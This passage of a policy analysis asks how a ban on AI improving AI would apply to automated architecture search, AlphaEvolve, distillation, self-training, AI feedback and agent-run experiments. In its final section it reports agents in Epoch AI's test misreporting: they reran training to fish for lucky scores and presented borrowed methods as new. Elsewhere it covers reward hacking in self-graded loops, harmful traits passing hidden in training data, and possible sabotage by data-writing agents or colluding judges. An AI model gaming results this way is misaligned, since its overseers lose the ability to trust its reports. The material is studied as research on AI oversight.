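None of these searches set off anything like an intelligence explosion, and the reasons matter for whether a ban should cover them. A search can't find anything better than the best option in its space, which people define. Zoph and Le's controller chose from four filter heights, four widths and four filter counts, or 64 combinations per layer. That allows more than 10²⁷ 15-layer networks, but all of them are variations on a type that people had already shown to work. Real and colleagues point out that, in spaces like this, advanced search methods often do only marginally better than picking designs at random, because people had already filled the spaces with good designs. Much of the credit for a "discovered" architecture therefore belongs to the people who chose the options.

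People also choose the score that a search tries to improve. Once a search has found the lowest error on a set of images, more searching is pointless until someone supplies a harder problem.

For a ban on recursive self-improvement, though, the most relevant limit is that the search program isn't improved by the models or settings it finds. Zoph and Le's controller got better at proposing designs as it trained, but it produced an image classifier, which can't design anything. Bayesian optimisation uses the same formula after finding a good learning rate as it did before. If another program tunes the searcher, that program stays fixed instead. Real and colleagues mention earlier attempts to evolve programs that improve themselves, and say that they dropped this requirement in their own work.

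Genewein and colleagues see more potential in work like AutoML-Zero. A better learning rule could increase the capability gained from each unit of computation in every later training run, including one that trains a better searcher. That is possible, but a learning rule devised by a person could do the same. The evolutionary program would still make random changes as before.

### When a language model proposes the changes

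AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the evolutionary loop but replaces the random changes with suggestions from a language model. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidates. The system then repeatedly draws earlier programs and prompts from its stores, has language models write modifications, compiles and scores the results, and keeps the best correct ones. It also preserves some variety, for instance in program length and complexity, to avoid getting stuck on one idea.

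This at least partly removes two of the old limits, leaving only the score firmly under human control. The search space is now any program in any programming language, so nobody has to list the options. The searcher can also improve, because a better language model should write better modifications.

Google used AlphaEvolve, which runs on its Gemini language models, to speed up Gemini's own training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which take up most of the time in training. Google DeepMind reported that this made the relevant code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. *Towards Scientific Intelligence*, a 2025 survey, also lists data centre scheduling and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses, so the same tool works on several inputs to AI development.

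The 1% saving is small, and it reduced the computation needed to train Gemini without making the model more capable. A company could spend the saved computation on a slightly larger training run, which might yield a slightly better Gemini that makes slightly better suggestions. So the loop exists, but its effect is very small unless many such gains compound.

Later work shows how much people still contribute. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) is a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. They spent many months working out what to ask for, because they discovered hidden constraints in their problems only when they saw early results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar human effort in designing probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, for example to detect misuse. Starting from a simple probe, AlphaEvolve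 produced and tested about 2,500 designs in a single large run. But before a large run, engineers typically had to design the environment, do a small trial run and work out why the results were worse on measures that AlphaEvolve had not been optimising. Then they had to fix the computing bottlenecks that the larger run exposed.

These are new forms of two old limits, the search space and the score. Writing an evaluator that can't be gamed is hard, and much of the human work now goes into it, though that may not last. Agents have also begun to choose their own experiments. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that together made a larger model train 11% faster.

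### Who counts as a found system

ControlAI's ban on AIs improving other AIs covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by human programmers. The ban can therefore treat two search programs that do the same job differently if only one was written by people.

The ban would allow Hyperband but not Zoph and Le's controller. A company could comply by replacing the controller with a hand-written evolutionary program or random choice, and would often lose little by doing so. In those cases, the ban would change the company's software but have little effect on what it could build.

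Even Bayesian optimisation isn't clearly exempt. Its Gaussian process has its own settings, such as how quickly the predicted error can change with the learning rate. Researchers usually choose these settings by mathematical optimisation, whereas Snoek and colleagues average over many possible values. Read literally, the definition would count only the usual version as containing a small found system, a distinction ControlAI presumably did not intend.

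In AutoML-Zero, people wrote the search program, but the search produced the learning algorithms. If someone uses one of these algorithms to train a model, a found system may be improving an AI, even though the algorithm is a few readable lines that a person could have written. The clarification that *A Narrow Path*'s drafters gave in the forum discussion of the plan doesn't settle whether evolutionary search counts as mathematical optimisation.

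The definition gives a more sensible result for AlphaEvolve. Its evolutionary loop is hand-written, but it contains a language model, which is a found system and would improve as AI does. A drafter could keep that result and drop the odd ones by adding a minimum size. Zoph and Le's controller had two layers of 35 units, so it probably had tens of thousands of parameters, compared with billions in a language model. A threshold between these sizes would exempt the controller and the Gaussian process. It would also encourage companies to build small specialised proposers. In DataOrchestra, a smaller planner did slightly better than a larger one, which suggests that such proposers might work well enough to matter.

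### Whether to exempt search

There is a good case for exempting all automated search from a ban. The methods have been standard for over a decade, they run on a single chip, and the simplest ones try options at random and keep what works. A ban on them would be impossible to enforce and would mostly burden people who train image classifiers. It would also restrict safety work, since engineers used the same tool to improve Gemini's probes and to speed up its training. And people still define the goal of each search, so they remain in control.

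The argument against a blanket exemption for automated search is that self-improvement may never look any different from it. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, argued that AI development consists of tasks, that ordinary tools can automate those tasks one by one, and that recursive improvement could therefore arise across many separate systems. No single AI would have to rewrite itself, so someone watching for an agent that modifies its own code would miss it. Genewein and colleagues, like Anthropic, attribute most progress in algorithms to small improvements rather than rare breakthroughs. Automated search produces such small improvements, so a blanket exemption might cover the main route by which AI would speed up its own development.

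Each argument is right about part of the field. The first fits Bayesian optimisation, successive halving, AutoML-Zero's evolution and probably the 2016 controller. These methods don't improve when AI in general does, so they can't drive a self-reinforcing loop, however useful they are. The second fits AlphaEvolve, whose suggestions should improve with each new Gemini model. An exemption for "search" or "optimisation" that did not distinguish between the two kinds of method would be easy to abuse, because almost any automated research, including that of Karpathy's agent, can be described as a search with a score.

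A drafter could therefore exempt searches in which no general-purpose model proposes the candidates. The exemption would not cover AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training code, though there would be no reason to restrict its use on encryption software. A rule based on human involvement or the size of the improvement might still allow the Gemini work, because a person chose the goal, wrote the evaluator and could read the resulting code, and the gain was 1%.

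## Training on AI-generated data, AI feedback and distillation

A search program can pick a new model's settings or design, but the model still learns from whatever data people give it. In the fourth reference case, AI supplies some of the data or feedback. Developers use four main methods and often combine several in one model.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of large models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) set out the standard method for classifiers, which give every possible label a raw score and convert the scores into probabilities.

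Suppose that, for a handwritten 2, the teacher's raw scores are 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7". The usual conversion gives 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.01%, so the student would learn little more than it could from the bare label "2". Hinton and colleagues therefore divide each score v by a number T, the temperature, before converting it:

p_i = exp(v_i / T) / Σ_j exp(v_j / T)

At T = 5, the probabilities become 68%, 21% and 11%, which carry the extra information that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. The student's loss is

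L = λ × T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + (1 − λ) × (−log s_c)

where q_i is the student's probability for label i at the same temperature, and s_c is its ordinary probability for the correct label c. The first term measures disagreement with the teacher and the second measures error on the true label. The factor T² stops the first term from losing influence as the temperature rises. λ sets the balance, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight on the teacher.

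A small network made 146 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits when it learned from the labels alone, and 74 when it also learned from a larger network, which itself made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they adjusted one setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the larger network gave for images of other digits.

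In distillation, people choose the teacher model, the examples and the temperature, and the teacher generates the answers. Language models often learn from the teacher's text rather than its probabilities. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1, compared two 32-billion-parameter models. The one distilled from a stronger model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the one that learned by trial and error scored 47.0%.

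### Keeping the answers that check out

A model can also learn from its own correct answers. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave a 6-billion-parameter model thousands of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question. The team discarded the attempts with wrong answers, trained the original model on the rest, and had the improved model try the questions again. They repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

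The scores stop rising because the model learns nothing from questions it keeps getting wrong. To delay this, the team gave the model the correct answer to each failed question, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning as if it had found it unaided. On a test of common sense, the model scored 72.5%, about the same as a model 30 times larger (73.0%). After 16 rounds of training on addition, it got 89.5% of sums right, compared with 76.3% for a version trained without any reasoning.

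In this method, people supply the questions and the answer key, and the model supplies the reasoning. The key is only a weak check on that reasoning, because each common-sense question has five options and a random guess backed by bad reasoning still passes a fifth of the time.

### AI feedback

Many questions have no answer key, so to train a chatbot, developers usually pay people to compare tens of thousands of pairs of answers, then use the comparisons to train a second model that scores answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human comparisons only when teaching Anthropic's assistant to avoid harmful answers. People wrote roughly ten principles. The model answered provocative requests, criticised each answer in light of one principle and rewrote it, and the team trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, the model picked the better of two answers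 according to a principle, and the team used its choices to train the scoring model.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human comparisons. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. For harmlessness, they wrote the principles and left the model to judge how these applied in each case.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to answer prompts and to grade the answers. They first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading. A separate model, which stayed fixed, wrote new prompts. The trained model wrote four answers to each prompt and graded them out of five using a human-written rubric. They then trained it to favor answers like the highest-graded one over answers like the lowest-graded one.

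With GPT-4 as the judge, the first version of the model beat GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, on 9.9% of prompts. This rose to 15.4% after one round of training on the model's own grades and 20.4% after two. The model's grades also agreed more closely with human rankings. On a small scale, this meets the condition for recursive self-improvement, because the improved model was better at producing training data for the next round. But Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds and expected the effect to level off. They also saw no improvement in mathematics or logic, and suggested that the method mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

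### Automatic checkers and self-play

If a program can check the answers, neither a person nor a model has to grade them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used this to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Here the model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program gave each answer a reward r for a correct result, or for code that passed its tests, and for following the required format. The training signal for answer i was

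A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16)

If all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. People supplied the questions, the answers and the tests, but no examples of how to reason.

DeepSeek then used the other three methods. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), an intermediate version of R1 wrote candidate answers, and the team selected the best and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training samples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's longer technical report, adds that the model that judged helpfulness learned from 66,000 comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. Finally, the company distilled R1 into several smaller models.

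In self-play, the model also writes the questions. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that writes short programs and sets itself puzzles about them, such as predicting a program's output. A computer runs each program to check the puzzle, and this stage uses no human-written examples. People still choose the kinds of puzzle and the starting model, which has already learned from human text.

The checker must be reliable, because a solver can exploit gaps in ordinary software tests by writing code that passes without doing the job. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) addresses this in self-play by using a formal verifier, a program that proves mathematically whether code meets its specification.

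### How far the loops run

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe two routes to rapid self-improvement, both of which they call speculative. In one, which they call recursive learning, a model generates training data, learns from it, becomes better at generating data and repeats the process, while the learning method stays the same. In the other, AI improves the algorithms.

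Most of the evidence so far shows the gains from recursive learning tapering off. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports six rounds of one form of self-play with a 4-billion-parameter model, whose average score on four tests levelled off after the third. Training can also fail when a model grades itself. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study that rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model improved at first, but it eventually learned to collect rewards without solving the problems, and its performance suddenly collapsed.

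In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) made much more progress in formal mathematics, where a program called Lean can check every proof. They started with a fixed set of 3,323 problems. One copy of a model wrote easier problems related to the unsolved ones, and a second copy tried to prove both. When the first copy was rewarded only for how hard its problems were for the second, the problems became needlessly convoluted. More than 80% had either-or conclusions, and they stopped helping the second copy. Progress continued after the team added a third copy to grade the problems for relevance and clarity.

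After 200 rounds, this model of 7 billion parameters had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model, which had trained on those same problems and made 6.3 million attempts in all. The team's fitted curve also levels off eventually, though about 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. During a long trial run, people had read the invented problems and rewritten the grader's instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

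Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, likewise find across 1,250 papers that the strongest results come from loops with formal proof checkers and the weakest from loops in which a model relies on its own evaluation of its work. In nearly all of the papers, people still audited the outcomes.

All of these loops select from the model's output in some way. Without selection, training successive models on their predecessors' output can cause model collapse, in which the models lose track of the original data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces this partly to sampling. Suppose a rare expression appears in one of every 1,000 sentences and a model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor. The chance that the expression never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the successor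 can't learn it from that data, and neither can any later model in the chain. Rare content disappears first, and the output eventually becomes uniform.

Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on encyclopedia text written by the previous version. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 20 to 28 points from 34, the score of the version trained on real text. When each round also included 10% of the original data, the model got only slightly worse.

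Researchers disagree about how much model collapse matters in practice. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress, but also an analysis that attributes many disaster scenarios to unrealistic training set-ups. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that enough human data prevents collapse, though the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied. DeepSeek's success with 800,000 selected samples suggests that selection matters at least as much as the data's source. Collapse therefore limits careless training loops, but the drafter of a rule can't count on it to stop developers who take more care.

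### Traits that pass through the data

Selection can only remove what a checker or a reader can recognise. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed a model to favour owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

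They then repeated the experiment with a teacher that gave harmful advice on many subjects as a side effect of being trained on insecure code. The team removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but about 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still harmful. In another version, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the team kept only correct solutions with no sign of bad intent. The rate was then about 8%, compared with below 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In an earlier account, *Subliminal Learning* (2025), the team reported that neither AI classifiers nor people reading the data could reliably find the trait in it.

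Useful skills can spread the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a model to count letters, then trained a second model on the first model's answers to unrelated questions. The second model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the first model.

The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same model or from closely matched ones. A successor that a company trains from scratch has a different starting point, so it probably would not inherit traits this way, although it could still learn from anything visible in the data. The risk is greater when a company builds several versions on one base model, as DeepSeek did with R1.

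The cause is also disputed. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the main finding, with somewhat different numbers. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of further training that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, ordinary training would be safer. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues suggests a more general cause, but it covers only a single small training step.

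Deliberate sabotage would be worse than accidental transmission. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents might embed dangerous knowledge or goals in large volumes of synthetic data, and that a model acting as judge might fail to report another model's harmful behaviour.

### Why a literal ban fails here

A ban on AI trained by AI would cover most current models, including some whose developers tried to avoid AI-generated data. DeepSeek trained R1's base model only on web pages and e-books and deliberately added no synthetic text, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any developer that collects recent web text faces the same problem. ControlAI's exemption for hand-written tools doesn't solve this problem.

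Such a ban would also rule out a safety method. Anthropic used AI feedback to make its assistant less harmful, and under the ban it would have had to go back to collecting human comparisons.

One narrower rule would depend on who chose the data. It would allow STaR and R1-Zero, for which people chose the questions, and restrict Absolute Zero. But it would also restrict agents that pick training examples from a human-written collection, while allowing an engineer to train a model on a million chatbot answers. The engineer would count as having chosen those answers even without reading them, and Cloud and colleagues' results suggest that reading them might not reveal what the model would learn from them.

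The rule could instead exempt students that are weaker than their teachers. This would allow ordinary distillation, in which the student usually ends up a little worse than the teacher and the best available AI gets no better. It would restrict STaR, self-rewarding training and Constitutional AI, in which the model learns from itself. But which model is stronger depends on the test. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad and the finished R1 only 78.8%, but R1 was far better at following instructions. Students also sometimes surpass their teachers, as Cloud and colleagues note. The exemption also conflicts with Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would temporarily stop a company's strongest new model from teaching anything.

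Another possibility is to restrict loops that repeat without human review. This addresses the fear of compounding improvement more directly than the other criteria, but the rule has to define a round. STaR has clear rounds, each ending with a newly trained model. R1-Zero generated a new batch of 8,192 answers every 16 training steps, or about 650 times in its 10,400 steps. If each batch counts as a round, the rule prohibits nearly all reinforcement learning, because nobody can review 650 batches of that size. If a whole training run counts as one round, Bailey and colleagues' 200 rounds of self-play count as only one. A drafter could require review after a fixed amount of computation, which is at least easy to measure.

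The source of the training signal is the criterion with the most evidence behind it, but whether a rule should exempt loops with outside checkers depends on which risk the drafter wants to reduce. Outside checkers let loops run further. DeepSeek avoided AI judges for reasoning tasks because models learned to exploit them, and used one only in the last 400 steps of R1's final training stage. Exempting loops with outside checkers would therefore exempt the ones that improve capabilities fastest, which is the wrong result for a drafter worried about speed. The exemption makes more sense for a drafter worried that flaws will pass from model to model, since a proof checker has no preferences to pass on. It still offers only partial protection, because Cloud and colleagues' mathematics solutions all had correct answers and transmitted harmful behaviour anyway.

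A drafter could combine the criteria and restrict only long training runs in which a model writes its own questions and nobody inspects the results along the way. That rule would cover Absolute Zero but not distillation, STaR or Constitutional AI. It would also exempt R1-Zero, despite its 62-point rise on AIME, because people wrote the questions.

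## AI-written code and automated experiments

AI systems now write most of the new code at Anthropic and Google. In some projects they also choose and run experiments, then decide what to try next. Several of the reference cases describe such work, from autocompletion through reviewed training code to the automated experiment loop. These cases differ mainly in what a person still decides and how often.

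### From a suggested line to a finished task

With code autocompletion, the programmer either presses a key to accept each suggestion or keeps typing. They decide every few seconds and see each line before it enters the program, though they can accept a line without checking it.

An agent works longer between human decisions. The programmer describes a task, and the model responds with an action, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a test. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result, perhaps an error message, to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. The cycle repeats until the tests pass or the agent stops without succeeding. The programmer then reads the finished change and decides whether to merge it into the company's shared code.

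People don't have to specify the task precisely. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a few lines of text that stated the goal but not the method. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

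Agents also do much larger jobs. In 2026, Anthropic began running Claude on chips made by AMD. This kind of move used to take dozens of engineers several months, partly because they had to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that do the core arithmetic on a chip. In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, an Anthropic co-founder said that Claude Mythos got the system working in three days with almost no human intervention, and ported or wrote nearly all the kernels.

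At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed code changes before they are merged. When the company ran it on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers still review code, but the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers spent the same amount of time on review as before, each line would get an eighth of the attention. The real drop is probably smaller, because engineers who no longer write code have more time to read it. Still, a rule that exempts AI-written training code "reviewed by a person" would apply whether that person read the code carefully or only skimmed it.

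In an automated experiment loop, a person chooses a score to improve, rather than defining a finished task, and returns hours or days later to a list of results.

### What the companies disclose

Anthropic has given three figures for the share of its code that AI writes. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who heads its coding agent Claude Code, put it at "pretty much 100%" (Nolan, 2026). The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The measured share for May was more than 80%, counting only lines merged into the main codebase. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its system for attributing lines has gaps and automatic tools, rather than people, produced some of the remaining lines. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the measured share was in the low single digits.

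*Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, from The Decoder, reports that Google's developers review this code after AI writes it. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% a year later. It covers all of Google, including products unrelated to building models, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figure. A legal limit on the share of AI-written code would have to specify which code counts.

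Anthropic says the eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality. In March 2026, it asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks this is also too high, partly because METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has found that developers can overestimate such gains.

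Success rates come closer to measuring what agents can do. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly did the job without correction. However, another copy of Claude judged this, and the mix of tasks changed over time.

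OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account of the company's research staff. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, the median researcher, a category that includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects, was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for a total of about 25 hours for every eight-hour day of human work, a ratio of 3.1. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 figure as the amount of work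 OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. That is the safer interpretation, because an agent may accomplish much more or much less in an hour than a person does.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six kinds of work: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code. By August, all six kinds had grown, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. This suggests, as OpenAI says, that people still make most of the plans. However, OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a decision takes few tokens. "Drop the second design and scale up the third" is nine words, while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines. Agents could take over a good share of the decisions without much changing planning's share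 of the output.

The record of human interventions is more informative than the share of AI-written code. Over six months, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. A company can count interventions from its own logs, and the number relates directly to how far agents work alone. OpenAI thinks companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and a figure like this would be a better one to report.

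Google DeepMind reports the least dramatic results. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), on the model of the same name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google lists the model as below both of its own warning thresholds for machine learning research.

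### Three experiment loops

In Autoresearch, a program Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, an AI agent works on the code that trains a small language model on one GPU. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and starts again (Karpathy, 2026). The technology blog techntrek (2026) estimates that the agent runs about a hundred experiments overnight.

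The agent may edit only one file. It can't change the data loading or the evaluation code, so it can't improve its score by making the test easier. The person normally writes instructions for the agent in plain text instead of editing the code.

The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. Lower is better. Training programs usually report the loss per token, but that depends on how much text each token holds. The conversion is

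bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Suppose one version of the model has a loss of 3.0 with tokens averaging four bytes, and another has a loss of 3.5 with tokens averaging five bytes. The second predicts the text better despite its higher loss, because it needs 1.01 bits per byte compared with 1.08 for the first. Measuring bits per byte lets the agent compare versions that split text into tokens differently.

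The five-minute limit means experiments use comparable amounts of compute, but it also favours changes that help early in training. A larger network that learns slowly at first would be rejected even if it would perform better after a month. The changes from Karpathy's two-day run carried over to a larger model, though Fortune notes that this model was also fairly small.

Anthropic gave its agents a more open problem in April 2026, and one from safety research: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. The score had a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap that a method closes:

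gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that scored 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 in computation, or $22.50 an hour.

The agents had about ten times as many hours as two people working a normal week, so the comparison is uneven. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, which goes further than the sixth reference case, in which a person chooses which results to keep. The work falls short of the seventh case because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents weren't building a successor.

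In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a harder test, in which the research group Epoch AI examined whether agents could invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. In the published method, SDPO, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours to beat a strong existing baseline.

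Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved only 15%. The method also seemed to copy existing techniques. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. This works because scores vary randomly from run to run. If a method has no effect and scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the baseline on average. The transcripts show that both agents knew this. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted them.

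Karpathy's loop has the same weakness, since it keeps a change whenever a five-minute run improves the score, and some of those improvements will be luck. The result on the larger model matters because lucky changes would have been unlikely to help again on a model that the agent hadn't used to select them.

Newer models did not fully solve Epoch AI's task either, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. So the agents had trouble both finding a new idea and implementing a known one.

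The gap between 97% in one test and 15% in the other is partly due to the different human results the agents had to match. Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had a week, while Owen and Bye compared theirs with SDPO, a published success. Most human attempts to invent a better training method never lead to a published success, so a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short of SDPO. Anthropic's result shows that agents could beat ordinary human effort when the score was clear, but Owen and Bye's shows that they weren't yet matching the best human work.

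### Typing and research

Sceptics say that most of these figures measure only how much code gets typed. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see AI's role in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". According to Rentier Digital's *Anthropic Said AI Might Build Itself. Then Filed for IPO*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, said Anthropic's account described just faster coding, entirely under human control. The blog also notes that Anthropic published its account three days after filing confidentially for a stock market listing, when it had good reason to sound impressive.

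OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code is easy to measure, but that nobody knows how it relates to research progress. Some of the extra code at Anthropic is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic hadn't considered them worth that much of anyone's time.

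Faster coding speeds up only the coding part of a project. Suppose half of a project's time is spent on coding and half on waiting for training runs and deciding what to do next. If agents make the coding eight times faster, the project takes 0.5/8 + 0.5, or 56%, of its former time. That makes it about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

Anthropic argues that agents now do much more than type code and are good at the incremental work behind most progress. If people choose the directions and Claude does the rest, each person can steer far more work than before, even if Claude never learns to choose good problems. Anthropic also suspects that research judgement is another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

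The argument about steering is persuasive as long as computing power keeps up, because more directions require more experiments. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's supply of chips had also grown, so it can't tell how much of the increase came from agents.

Google's results support the sceptics more directly. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research about six months after AI's share of its new code reached 75%. The two findings have different scopes, and Google has its own reason to be cautious about finding acceleration, since crossing its thresholds would call for stronger safeguards. Still, they show that a company can automate most of its coding without speeding up its research by a similar factor. On the available evidence,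 the sceptics are right about lines of code, but their case is weaker for automated experiments, where agents already choose what to test.

### What a commit log leaves out

Programmers record changes to their code with a tool called git. Each saved change, or commit, lists the altered lines, the time, the account that made it and a short description. An inspector looking for AI that improves AI would naturally start with the commit log. If the company labels its agents' work, the inspector can use the log to calculate the share of lines that AI wrote, but can learn little from it about which lines matter.

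A commit log can make routine engineering look like a bigger contribution than a research advance, and the message for either could be "update training script". For example, an agent might write a 400-line data loader, the software that feeds text to the chips during training, without changing how capable the finished model is. Dropout, which sets some of the network's internal values to zero at random during training, was an important idea when it was new, but it takes only a line or two of code.

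Karpathy's agent produces this kind of log. According to Garry's List, the agent works on a separate copy of the code and adds a commit whenever it finds better settings. A new batch size and a new network design both appear in the log as commits.

The log also doesn't show who had the idea. An engineer might explain a new method in detail and have Claude write the code, or Claude might propose the method and the engineer might reply "go ahead". Either way, the result is a commit by Claude with the engineer's approval, and only the conversation before it shows whose idea the method was.

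Agents' own reports can't fill this gap. In Epoch AI's test, the models presented methods as new in their write-ups, but their reasoning showed that the methods came from existing work. Owen and Bye learned this from the transcripts, so a serious inspection would need transcripts too. But agents at OpenAI run for 25 hours per human working day, so people could read only a small sample.

A rule might instead exempt routine engineering and restrict new ideas, if someone could tell them apart. Moving Claude to AMD's chips is a hard case for that rule. Rewriting known arithmetic for another chip is routine, and it made no model more capable. But it gave Anthropic access to a fourth family of chips, and the company could use the extra computation to train a stronger model. The rule would allow this work but restrict a new training method that saved the same amount of computation, even though the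 two would have similar effects.

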